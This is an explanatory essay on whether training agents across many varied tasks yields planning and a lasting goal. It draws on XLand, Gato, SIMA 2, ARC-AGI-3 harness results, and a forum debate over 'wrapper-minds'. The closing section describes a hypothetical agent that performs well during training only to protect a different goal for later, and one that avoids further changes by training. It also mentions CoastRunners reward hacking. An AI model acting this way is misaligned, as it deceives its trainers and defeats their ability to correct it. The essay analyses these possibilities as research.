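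This looks like a change of plan, and the researchers say it hints at "intentional decisions". But the goal attention module should also produce this behaviour once the network has learned that visible objects are easier to reach. Another game suggests that the agent's comparisons had limits. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, players earned reward by holding a coloured sphere unless the opponent held one that beat it. Against an opponent that always went for the yellow sphere, the final agent succeeded by stealing that sphere, but it did not seek out the purple sphere, which beat yellow.

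In one striking episode, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor with no existing way up, a situation that could not occur in its training worlds. It moved around and threw objects about. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place, walked up it like a ramp and reached the pyramid.

The agent's estimate of future reward rose sharply only once the slab was frozen and the pyramid was in view. This suggests that it had not expected its throws to produce a ramp, which counts against the more generous reading that it understood it needed a ramp and made one. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it may have had a habit of disturbing its surroundings when nothing else worked. The agent still had to use the slab once it landed, but a rule such as "freeze an object that leads upwards, then climb it" could account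 for that. The agent failed when it had to build several ramps in succession. It also failed to bridge a chasm, because it fell in and could not get out. No training world had contained an inescapable pit, so the agent had never needed to consider whether a move was reversible.

In the third episode, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. The solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent pushed the cubes together, looked at them and rearranged them repeatedly for several dozen seconds, until it found a correct arrangement by chance and stopped.

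Since the agent couldn't see its reward, stopping suggests that it recognised the solution. But recognising a solution is easier than working one out in advance. The agent tried arrangements in the world rather than predicting and comparing them before it acted, so a rule of "keep shuffling until it looks right" would produce the same behaviour. The researchers call this a possible "general heuristic *fallback* behaviour" for when the agent can't generalise directly. Such a heuristic is useful across a huge range of games, so it illustrates how varied training can produce a broader heuristic instead of a planner.

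An analysis of the agent's internal activity across 30,000 games supports part of the generous reading. The activity reliably indicated whether the agent was earning reward, even though the agent never received that information directly. It did not reliably indicate whether the relations in options the agent wasn't pursuing were true. This is more consistent with an agent that closely tracks one option than with one that weighs them all in detail. However, the analysis included no interventions like those on the Sokoban agent, so it can't show that the agent used this information.

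### When the rules are new as well

The 2021 agent could rely on familiar physics in every game. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) removed part of that advantage with XLand 2.0, which adds rules that transform objects. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come near each other. The researchers estimated that there are at least 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

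Their system, the Adaptive Agent, often had to discover the rules, because the game could hide all or part of them. It played each task several times in a row. The world returned to its starting state after each attempt, or *trial*, but the agent kept its memory. Its weights stayed fixed, so any improvement between trials was in-context learning.

| | XLand agent (2021) | Adaptive Agent (2023) |
|---|---|---|
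| Worlds | Vary | Vary |
| Rules of the world | The same in every game | Vary, and are often hidden |
| Goals | Up to three options, each with up to three relations | One relation or its negation |
| Other players | One or two, with various goals | None, or one with the same goal |
| Reward | Hidden from the agent | Visible after each step |
| Attempts at each task | One | One to six in training |

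The later agent, trained by Bauer and colleagues, had simpler goals than its predecessor. Most of the variety they added was in the rules, so their results are better evidence about adaptation than about pursuing arbitrary goals.

In one test task, Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent must hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube from a pair of objects, while another destroys objects needed to make it. In its first trials, the agent tried different combinations and either found the solution or reached a dead end. In later trials, it collected the right objects more efficiently. After eight trials, its score was close to that of a version with extra training on the test tasks.

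The agent's score improved with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. It kept improving up to 13 trials, although it had never had more than six in training. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks. The agent's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs over the first few trials. Some people reported lag in the controls, so comparing rates of improvement is fairer than comparing scores.

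"Human timescale" refers only to learning at test time. The people had practised on 23 tasks beforehand, while the agent had trained for 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play. People could also solve a task that the agent could not, which required pushing two fragile objects together using a third as a tool. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

Bauer and colleagues describe the agent's early trials as "hypothesis-driven exploration". A simpler description is that it had learned to try untested combinations, remember the results and repeat what worked. The agent's first-trial scores favour the simpler description, because they were the same whether it had one trial or eight. The agent could see how many trials it had left, and a careful planner might give up some reward in the first of eight trials to gather information for the other seven. The researchers note that not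 doing so may be the best policy for these tasks, or that training may have discouraged such sacrifices by rewarding every trial and giving later rewards less weight.

As in the 2021 system, the designers built prediction into the agent. Part of the network learned to predict rewards, future value and the agent's own actions up to four steps ahead, and training used these predictions to improve the policy. The agent's design has no explicit stage for comparing plans before acting, though the network could have learned to compare them internally.

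### Larger and more complex collections of tasks

The 2023 study also tested the effect of variety more directly. Bauer and colleagues trained identical networks on tasks from one of two pools:

| | Worlds | Games | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large pool | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Each network trained for 25 billion steps. Those trained on the large pool scored higher on new tasks, especially those on which agents tended to do worst. The advantage was greater for a network with 75 million weights in its transformer than for one with 23 million. The researchers conclude that large networks are more likely to overfit a small pool, meaning that they fit its particular tasks so closely that they do worse on new ones.

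But neither network could have trained on more than a fraction of the small pool's 200 million tasks. Each selected task ran for 30 episodes, and each episode had at least one trial of at least 75 steps, so 25 billion steps could cover at most about 11 million tasks. The networks trained on this pool probably overfitted to its worlds and games, which recurred in new combinations, rather than to whole tasks. The experiment increased the number of worlds and games together, so it can't show which helped more.

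Another experiment kept the number of tasks roughly constant and changed their complexity. Two groups of agents each had 50,000 games, but one trained in 4,000 different worlds and the other in a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. For agents trained in the empty room, enlarging the network improved performance up to 42 million transformer weights and then made it worse. For those trained in varied worlds, performance kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size tested.

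The empty room had slightly more tasks, at 250 million, so the number of tasks does not explain the result. Hubinger and colleagues left the same ambiguity in their own measure of variety, since thousands of arrangements of one room may require little that is new. But the two groups began by imitating different teachers, and each was tested in its own kind of world. Bauer and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the teachers from that of complexity.

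The benefit of variety again depended on the training method. Agents trained on uniformly sampled tasks did much worse than agents trained on selected ones. The most effective selection method trained agents only on an archive of at most 1,000 tasks at a time, chosen because the agent's reward predictions were least accurate on them. Network design also mattered. A plain recurrent network failed to adapt between trials, but it recovered most of the transformer's performance when it could look up its own earlier activity. The largest transformer, with 265 million weights, did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch, but better when both first imitated a teacher with 23 million. The larger network could represent a better policy, but training from scratch on the same tasks did not reliably find it.

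### Smaller versions for other laboratories

A single training run of the Adaptive Agent took about five weeks, and DeepMind did not release XLand. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) therefore built *XLand-MiniGrid*, an open, two-dimensional version that runs at millions of steps per second. In one of its tasks, putting a blue pyramid next to a purple square turns both into a red circle, which the agent must then place beside a green circle. If the agent first puts the purple square beside a yellow circle, it can no longer succeed.

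In their experiments, Nikulin and colleagues hide both the goal and the rules from the agent, so it has to discover what it should do. An agent could do well in this setting without being able to follow a stated goal, so the test differs from the one in the 2021 study.

The collection has four levels of variety, with at least a million sets of rules in each and up to 18 rules in a task. In preliminary tests, a standard agent had much room for improvement on new problems, even at the lowest level of variety. Comparing the levels will not isolate the effect of variety, because each higher level also adds longer chains of rules, which make it harder on average. *Kinetix* (2024) applies the open-ended approach to physics-based control tasks, where an agent must handle different mechanical problems as well as different goals.

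### Adaptation, given goals and lasting goals

The Adaptive Agent is strong evidence that broad training can produce agents that adapt to new situations, at least when the new tasks come from the same generator. Its memory lets it discover rules it could not have known in advance. The earlier agent is more relevant to the claim about arbitrary goals, which Stooke and colleagues tested by changing its goal mid-game.

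The researchers used 500 tasks with simple goals and no active opponents. The agent pursued one goal for half the length of a normal game, then received another and played on for a full game's length. In training, the goal had never changed during a game. The agent still did almost exactly as well as one whose memory the researchers wiped when the goal changed. This is good evidence that the agent takes its goal from the input throughout the game, rather than simply settling on one at the start.

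The range of goals is still limited. An XLand goal describes a state of the world at one moment, so it cannot require the agent to do one thing and then another. Even if reaching such a goal takes hundreds of steps, its depth in the terms of the world-model theorem is about 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that depth. The agent can pursue a very large number of goals, but all of them combine familiar relations and objects from XLand's vocabulary.

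Neither agent gives much support to the claim about a lasting objective. The 2021 agent did have some tendencies that persisted across games. It often removed other players who were holding an object it needed, whatever those players were trying to do. It also became more likely to avoid conflict as training progressed, choosing the uncontested sphere more often when either of two equally distant spheres would satisfy its goal and the other player wanted one, even though this did not necessarily raise its average score in that game.

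The agent's persistent preference for avoiding conflict looks a little like a value of its own, but it could also be a habit. Avoiding conflict probably helped in many training games, and the agent could have kept doing it in a game where it made little difference. The goal-switching test suggests that the agent doesn't cling to its first goal. The test would not detect an agent that followed each new instruction to serve some further objective, although training that rewarded only the stated goal gave the agent no evident reason to develop one.

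## What have agents trained on many games, robots and virtual worlds shown?

The XLand agents learned by trial and error in games built from a small set of objects and relations. Most agents trained on a wider mix of tasks have learned mainly by imitating recordings of people or specialised AI systems. Imitation makes it practical to combine tasks that have almost nothing in common, but it rewards agents for matching the recorded actions rather than for succeeding at the task.

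### Gato's 604 tasks

Gato, a DeepMind system, plays Atari games, controls a robot arm, captions images and holds simple conversations with one set of weights. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it on 604 tasks, 596 of which involved choosing actions. They turned words, image patches, joint angles and button presses into one sequence of tokens. A transformer with 1.2 billion weights learned to predict the text and actions in that sequence.

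Most of the recordings came from specialist agents, each trained by reinforcement learning on its own task, though Gato itself received no reward. Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only the episodes that earned at least 80% of the expert's score.

Some tasks look alike, so Gato also needed a way to tell them apart. During training, a quarter of its sequences began with an extract from another episode of the same task. Half of these extracts came from the end of an episode, so they could show Gato the result it should reach. In tests, Gato received the opening of a successful demonstration.

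Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks, on a scale where random play scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games matched or beat the average human on 44 of them. On the other seven, even the experts that supplied the training recordings had played below human level.

This could be *interference*, where training on some tasks makes a network worse at others. Or Gato may have had too little practice at those 51 games, which supplied only 9.5% of its training sequences. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network would do better.

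### Copying the better players

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained one network on recorded play from 41 Atari games and kept five other games for testing. The recordings came from agents at every stage of learning, so a network that copied them all would often play as badly as a beginner.

They therefore trained the network to predict a player's *return*, the total reward still to come, before predicting the action. When the network plays, the software first chooses a return that is both high and plausible. The network then predicts what a player about to earn that return would do. The software chooses each possible return R with a probability that rises with this score:

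log P(R) + κ(R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low)

P(R) is the network's estimate of how likely the return is, and κ sets how much extra weight the software gives high returns. Lee and colleagues used κ = 10 and a scale from −20 to 100. A return of 100 therefore gains 5 points over a return of 40, which multiplies its relative chance of selection by e⁵, or about 148. The software still usually selects 40 if P(40) is a thousand times P(100).

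The network averaged 126% of human level over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for its training data. It outscored plain copying on 31 of the 41 games, though separate networks trained on single games still did best.

This procedure favours actions associated with good outcomes, so it is closer to goal pursuit than plain imitation is. But programmers built in the preference for high returns, and the software compares possible returns without predicting where each available action would lead. The procedure therefore provides little evidence that training on many games produces search.

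### What copying rewards

The toy model of search assumes that training rewards good performance on each task, but imitation learning rewards matching the expert's recorded action. If the situation reliably predicts that action, a network can learn it without representing the expert's aim. Recordings of 500 experts with 500 different aims give the network more behaviour to copy, but no single objective that explains all of it.

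Training a network to imitate experts can still favour search when the experts search. Gato's training included Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A network might have to work out a solution to an unfamiliar level to predict an expert's pushes.

Reed and colleagues examined Gato's internal activity on 11 tasks. Activity from the same task clustered together, and clusters for related tasks were close to each other. The clustering suggests that Gato identifies which task it faces, but doesn't show whether it then plans.

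Agents that learn by imitation and respond only to what is currently on screen can be surprisingly competent. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The videos included an on-screen gamepad showing the player's inputs, from which software could recover the actions. NitroGen takes a single frame and produces the next 16 actions. It receives no instructions and has no memory of earlier frames, and giving it more frames did not help.

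Without further training, NitroGen had some success at fighting enemies, crossing platforms and exploring. It did about equally well on fixed layouts, which it may have seen in training, and on levels generated anew each time. NitroGen has no memory, so it can't carry a plan from one group of actions to the next, although it could make a new one from each frame. Magne and colleagues chose test tasks in which the opening screen gives enough information to act correctly, so their results are weak evidence of how it would do in games where a player has to remember what has already failed.

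Agents trained by copying can also keep habits even when their training data is very varied. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent whose training data covers over 500 games. After the main phase of training, it sometimes pressed the space bar to jump even when its instructions gave the up arrow as the jump key. It also tended to press W, a common key for moving forward, whatever the situation.

The developers responded by randomly changing the keys in the recordings and describing the new controls in the instructions. If X now meant "move forward", the network had to use the instructions to predict the right key. Training on hundreds of games had not removed the shortcut because the same keys did similar jobs in many of them.

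*Game-TARS* is also designed to plan only when it needs to. Its developers looked for moments when a version that acted without written reasoning failed to predict the human player's action, and added reasoning only there. This is a practical way to combine reactions with deliberation, but because the developers chose when the agent should reason, it doesn't show what varied training would produce on its own.

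### When other tasks help and when they hurt

To measure how varied training affects later learning, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of Gato's training. They then *fine-tuned* smaller versions of the network, training them further on a limited number of demonstrations of each omitted task. For comparison, they did the same with networks that had trained on less varied data or had no earlier training.

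| New task | Earlier training on all other data | Earlier training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a small margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Helpful, but no better than training in similar worlds | Helpful |
| Boxing on Atari | No benefit | No benefit |

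Similarity between the earlier training data and the new task appears to explain much of this pattern. The apple task uses fairly natural-looking images, so practice with photographs could help. The boxing game looks very different from the other training data, and a network with no earlier training seemed to do better on it than any of the pretrained networks.

Earlier training helped much more on a real robot. Every robot recording in Gato's original training showed a red block going on a blue one. Reed and colleagues collected 500 demonstrations of putting the blue block on the green one instead, and added some simulated examples. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. But Gato still needed nearly three hours of new demonstrations to learn a change that a person could explain in a sentence.

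Lee and colleagues also found that training on other games helped. They fine-tuned networks on 1% of the available data for each of their five held-out games. Networks that used a learning method called CQL did better if they had first trained on the 41 other games. The Decision Transformer learned best, but the network without earlier training used CQL, so the gap between those two does not isolate the value of the other games.

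NitroGen's gains were smaller and less even. Magne and colleagues held out each of two games in turn and compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on the same data. In one game, earlier training produced an average relative gain of 10% in task completion. With only 30 hours of data, the relative gain reached 52% on some kinds of task. A rise from 25% to 38%, for example, would be a gain of that size.

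NitroGen's training was also less varied than the number of games suggests. Fifteen games had more than 1,000 hours of video each, so together they supplied over a third of the total. Like the tests of Gato and the Decision Transformer, the NitroGen experiment compares broad training with narrower training or none, and doesn't show how the benefit grows with each additional game. RoboCasa365 comes closer to measuring the effect of adding tasks by comparing training on 50 and 300 household tasks, but the larger set also had more data.

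### Robots and new combinations

Robot studies have found the same mix of helpful transfer and rigid behaviour. *RoboCat* (2023) reports that training on several robot tasks helped with others and that its agent adapted quickly to many new tasks on real robots. *MA-VLA* (2026) tested whether three robot arms could carry out familiar steps in a new order.

The arms had learned to stack coloured cubes in the order blue, green, red. A basic version of the system succeeded in 48% of attempts at that order and in none at three other orders. Dividing the task into small "atomic" actions raised success on the familiar order to 58%, but success on the new orders stayed at zero. Adding two training techniques, Arm Shuffle and View Dropout, raised success on the new orders to 15.3%, while success on the familiar order fell to 53%.

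A planner with a working model of the task should have coped with a new order, as should a set of skills that could be freely recombined. The basic system apparently learned something more rigid, in which each movement depended on the usual sequence. Successful recombination therefore also needs explaining, because a network can have the right skills without being able to rearrange them.

### New games without new demonstrations

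SIMA 2, an agent from Google DeepMind, acts in games it has not trained on, without fine-tuning. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, first on recordings of people playing while following written instructions, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. The training covered seven commercial games and three research environments. The agent sees the screen, receives its goal in words and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse.

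The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft. Neither game was part of its gameplay training. SIMA 2 outperformed its predecessor, SIMA 1, by over 10% in each game. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 kinds, while SIMA 1 completed tasks of only two kinds, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

People who played video games but were new to ASKA and Minecraft succeeded on their first attempts in about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team describe the agent as approaching that level, but caution against comparing the scores too closely. People more often ran out of time, while the agent tended to fail because it explored poorly.

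Training on games did not produce this ability by itself. SIMA 1 had trained on nearly all the same environments, but it had learned language only from the descriptions attached to gameplay. Gemini's broad training was not enough either. Without gameplay training, two Gemini models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks, even in the ten training environments. SIMA 2 combined Gemini's knowledge with practice at acting, but it differs from SIMA 1 in too many ways for a comparison to show how much the knowledge and the practice each contributed. Gemini had probably also been trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, so the agent was unfamiliar mainly with acting in the game.

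After the extra training, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini model by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on difficult science questions, all in relative terms. The SIMA Team call these losses minor, but losing almost a fifth of the science score is substantial. The team had tried to prevent such losses by mixing the gameplay with some data of the kind Gemini was originally trained on. *Actions as Language* (2025) reports a similar problem in robots and proposes describing robot actions in ordinary words, so that the new data is more like the language model's earlier training data.

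SIMA 2 is good evidence that an agent can accept many different goals. Asked to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red house. It also understood an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as an instruction to chop down a tree. It stops when it finishes a task, which shows no sign of a lasting objective. But its training included examples of standing still after finishing, so this is weak evidence about what goals it might otherwise have acquired.

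The agent also improved at ASKA without more human demonstrations. A Gemini model scored videos of its attempts out of 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. Its scores eventually passed 50, the threshold for success, across the whole of a fixed set of tasks. The agent did not set the tasks or the standard of success itself.

### Working out the goal

Having to discover the goal is a harder test of an agent's flexibility. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a collection of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on cells, but has to discover the controls, the rules and the objective. In one game, described in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it.

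Each game has at least six levels. A player earns credit only for completed levels, and later levels carry more weight. Using more actions than people needed reduces the credit, so trying everything scores badly. The developers checked that a million steps of random play could not complete any level after the first.

They checked for novelty by asking whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If the separate solutions had 1,000 lines each, a joint solution of 1,000 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too similar. This is a practical way to measure how much the solutions to different tasks have in common, which the toy model of search leaves vague.

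Very broad training can still make success on such a test less informative. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a developer could generate millions of puzzles similar to those in a benchmark, and that a model trained on them might need little or no adaptation during the test. The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving a puzzle from one of them, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number-to-colour mapping, though its prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the mapping.

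In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% for the model in one set-up and 99.9% in another. Both scores come from the semi-private games, which are separate from the public examples.

### Why one model has two scores

The set-ups differ in their *harness*, the software that connects a model to a game and controls what it can remember. In the Standard harness, the model keeps notes that it chooses to write, but loses its private reasoning between moves. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and condenses older material when the record grows too long. ARC Prize tested Astra in both, with different amounts of reasoning:

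| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An earlier experiment shows why memory matters so much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was losing its reasoning after every action and that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. As a result, the model had to work out much of the game again on each move. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that people can solve each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

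The Standard score is better for comparing models from different developers because they all use the same simple interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% in the Adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. The Adapter score better shows what Astra can learn during a game when it can use its own earlier reasoning. The Adapter doesn't supply the rules or the objective, so the higher score still reflects the model's adaptation.

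On 96.0% of levels in the Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting also used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. This is evidence that it didn't solve the games by trying a huge number of moves.

A third harness, PRO-LONG, provides more direct evidence of search because it let Astra write and run code. Astra wrote search algorithms, planners and models of the games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. These programs combine a world model with search, but they don't show that the network performs the same search internally when it can't run code. Astra's training may also have taught it standard ways to write such programs, in which case deciding to build a planner could itself be a learned skill.

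The results are strong evidence that Astra can adapt in a limited kind of world. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed, predictable rules and definite endings, and doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. The scores can't rule out that Astra trained on many similar puzzles.

Working out a game's objective is different from having a lasting one. The game shows which level the player has reached, so a model trained to complete tasks can look for whatever advances the level. The test doesn't measure whether the model carries any aim from one game to the next.

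### What the added breadth bought

The best-supported benefit of training on many tasks is that one network can learn to perform hundreds of them, though specialists often do better on their own tasks. Broad training can also reduce the practice a new task requires, but this depends on the tasks having something useful in common. For example, it helped Gato much more with learning to stack blocks than with learning to play the Atari game Boxing.

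In the early systems, broad training on recorded behaviour helped less with new tasks when the system got no further training on them. Without fine-tuning, Gato stacked unfamiliar block shapes about as often as a published system trained only on stacking, so training on hundreds of other tasks gave it no clear advantage. Lee and colleagues left open whether their network could play a new Atari game without further training.

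SIMA 2 and Astra succeed in unfamiliar games without new demonstrations, but both start from models trained on enormous amounts of text. Astra also depends heavily on remembering its own reasoning. To measure how much the variety of games contributes to their success, developers would have to change only the number of games in training and keep the language model and its memory the same.

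## Does variety in training give an agent one lasting goal, and the intended one?

The agents in the game experiments took their goals from an instruction or worked them out from the game. None of the tests revealed an aim that lasted from one game to the next, so the case for a lasting objective rests mainly on argument. Thane Ruthenis makes that case in the 2022 forum post *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. He uses *wrapper-mind* to mean a general problem-solver attached to a fixed measure of value. Nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, published earlier that year, had criticised the idea that advanced AI would take this form.

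Ruthenis claims that any sufficiently strong agent that emerges from training on a reward R would represent R explicitly and pursue only R. In the discussion that followed, he explained that he meant the natural goal behind the reward, not the reward signal itself. For example, an agent that earns reward for reaching cheese would have the goal of finding the cheese.

### From varied environments to a single aim

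Ruthenis accepts that heuristics are often as good as explicit planning, and much faster. A calculator can do its job perfectly without any goal. A set of drives, each active in certain situations, as shard theory describes, can together substitute well for R.

Such a substitute, or *proxy*, earns the same reward as R only in environments where it correlates with R. Ruthenis argues that if the training environments are varied enough, every proxy will stop correlating with R in at least one of them, so an agent that pursues the proxy will score badly there and training will correct it. Only an agent that pursues R itself will score well in all of them.

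His case for the second claim depends on scarcity. In some environments, the agent will have barely enough resources to succeed, so it fails if it uses any of them on another goal. Training then weakens the other goal, and the more distracting that goal is, the more training weakens it. For the same reason, training encourages the agent to gather every resource that might help with R.

Suppose a household robot is rewarded for washing the dishes, which takes 90 minutes, and also has a goal of polishing the taps, which takes 20. With a two-hour battery, it can do both in either order. With a 100-minute battery, it runs out of power before finishing the dishes if it polishes first, so training weakens the polishing goal. But a robot that washes the dishes first and polishes with whatever power is left earns the full reward with either battery. Scarcity therefore gives the rewarded goal priority,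 but doesn't necessarily eliminate other goals.

Ruthenis points out that the agent can't know in advance when resources will run short. This is a good reason to save power before the dishes are clean, but a much weaker one afterwards, unless more power or effort could still increase the reward.

He expects training to move agents towards being wrapper-minds, but not to produce a perfect one. The process he expects is complicated and may stop halfway, as he thinks it did with humans. He also expects gradient descent to be bad at giving an agent exactly the goal its developers intended.

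### Three goals that fit the same levels

A platform game shows what the first claim requires. The agent earns a reward of 1 for touching a coin. In ordinary levels, it starts on the left and the coin is against the wall at the right-hand end. The agent might learn to seek the coin, the right-hand wall, or the far end (whichever end is farther from where it started). The table gives the reward the agent would earn by pursuing each goal perfectly and stopping when it gets there.

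| Level | Seeks the coin | Seeks the right-hand wall | Seeks the far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts on the left, coin at the right-hand end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starts on the left, coin in an alcove off the main route | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Starts on the right, coin at the left-hand end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Starts near the right, coin at the right-hand end | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As with the mazes full of red doors, a million more ordinary levels would not distinguish between the three goals. Mirrored levels, where the agent starts on the right and the coin is on the left, rule out the right-hand wall as the goal but not the far end. Putting the coin in an alcove rules out both proxies, though it doesn't distinguish them from each other.

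Ruling out these two proxies doesn't rule out every alternative. If the coin is always at one end or the other, an agent could check both ends and ignore the alcoves. Even with all four kinds of level, an agent could follow the rules "go to a coin if one is in sight" and "otherwise, explore". An agent following these rules could earn the full reward without having a lasting objective.

Ruthenis is right that a proxy must differ from R in some situation, or it would not be a different goal. But his conclusion also requires such situations to come up in training often enough for the lost reward to change the agent.

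### Another goal can earn the same reward

The forum user cfoster0, in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, objects that Ruthenis combines two questions. The first is whether an agent's motivation is structured as a single fixed goal, a set of competing drives or a collection of reflexes. The second is what the agent is motivated towards. An argument that training produces a single fixed goal would not establish that the goal is R, and an agent's behaviour could serve R without the agent having a single goal.

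An agent with a different lasting goal could also earn just as much reward. In the platform game, an agent that wants to reach the far end might understand that training will change it if it misses coins. It could then take every coin during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Every entry in the table for the far end would become 1, and no level would distinguish this agent from one that wants coins.

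Ruthenis replied that such an agent would in effect have turned itself into an R-pursuer. It would abandon R only in situations unlike its training, and more varied training leaves fewer of those. cfoster0 answered that the agent would still be pursuing its own goal and would treat R only as a means to it. Training covers a tiny part of a practically unlimited range of possible situations. To cover the rest, developers would have to anticipate every situation a clever agent might bring about.

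Both agents in this exchange have a lasting objective. Even if the argument from variety showed that training produces such an objective, it would leave open whether the objective was the intended one. Adding more levels helps against an agent that naively pursues a proxy, but gives no direct protection against an agent that knows what the levels are for.

### How much variety is enough?

cfoster0 also worried that Ruthenis's claim could become true by definition. If training produces a competent agent that doesn't pursue R, a defender can always reply that the environments were not varied enough or that training was too weak. The claim would then amount to saying that training hard enough to produce an R-pursuer will produce an R-pursuer.

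Ruthenis largely accepted this description but thought the claim was still useful, because each additional training situation gives more information about what R is. With complete variety and no remaining errors, training would single out R, and real training would approximate this ideal. cfoster0 saw no reason to treat that as the relevant ideal, because the information might improve only the agent's world model and not shape its goals. The agent would then know exactly what R rewards without wanting it.

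Training might also never reach the ideal. cfoster0 suggested that if singling out R took a trillion episodes, a capable agent might settle on a proxy within the first million and find a way to avoid further changes. Alternatively, constant changes of environment might prevent any consistent goal from forming.

To avoid circular reasoning, a developer would need to measure variety without looking at the resulting goal. In the platform game, the developer could state in advance the share of levels in which the coin is away from the far end, then check whether the agent seeks the coin or the far end in a new level. This makes the claim testable only for proxies the developer has thought of.

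Another commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* raised a related problem. Gradient descent stops changing an agent once it earns the maximum reward in every training situation. An R-pursuer would then be stable, but so would a bundle of drives that wins every chess game and crosses every room in training. Ruthenis replied that such a bundle must either perform worse than an R-pursuer somewhere or behave just like one. If it performs worse and a series of small improvements leads from the bundle to an R-pursuer, gradient descent will follow them.

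That reply works only if the bundle fails during training. If the bundle matches an R-pursuer in every training situation, training does not push it to become one, even if the two would behave differently elsewhere. The path of small improvements also has to exist, and Hubinger and colleagues raised the same reachability problem for search.

The agent's own behaviour can block that path. In reinforcement learning, an agent gets feedback only on what it does. In the racing game CoastRunners, a boat can earn points by circling a lagoon and hitting targets. According to cfoster0, a boat that happens to discover this early earns points, circles more, and so reaches the finishing line less often. Training can reinforce finishing only when the boat finishes, even if finishing is worth far more.

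Ruthenis accepted that he had given too little attention to exploration. He suggested that any training that could produce a very general agent would have to make it curious enough to find better strategies. That seems reasonable for strategies that open up many new possibilities, but less convincing for a small detour that would distinguish between two goals, such as an alcove that a successful agent has no reason to enter.

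### The generator of new heuristics

Ruthenis then offered a revised argument that relies less on ideal training. Suppose the environments are so varied that the heuristics they require will not fit in the agent's memory. The agent must then create new heuristics as it acts, so training has to build a *generator* of heuristics. Training will strengthen the generator only when the heuristics it produces lead to reward, so the generator should come to produce heuristics that serve R. It would also need to be able to override the older heuristics, since some of them would stop serving R when the environment changed.

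The idea resembles the toy model from 2019, in which search becomes more worthwhile as the number of tasks grows, because training is limited. Ruthenis adds that training also shapes what the search is for. He imagines an agent that uses the generator to help it win a race in one episode and make doughnuts in another. If only winning races earns reward, training reinforces both the generator and the habit of using it for races. Over many episodes, the agent should acquire a very flexible generator that it uses only to win races.

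cfoster0 agreed that a capable agent needs a way to adapt to new situations, but denied that the generator has to govern the rest. A bundle of drives could call it as a temporary tool, store the new heuristics it produces and carry on as before. The call could itself depend on a heuristic, such as "in an unfamiliar place, work out how to get back to a familiar one". The reply draws on nostalgebraist, who describes human abilities as powerful tools that people can apply to many different goals without a fixed goal in charge.

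In varied environments, even winning races requires solving many smaller problems. The agent might use the generator to work out how to build a boat, read a map, persuade a teammate or repair an engine. Training would then favour a generator that can work on almost any problem. The more varied the problems, the less the generator itself has to be tied to R. The problems could come from a fixed goal, or from a set of drives that have each learned when to use the generator.

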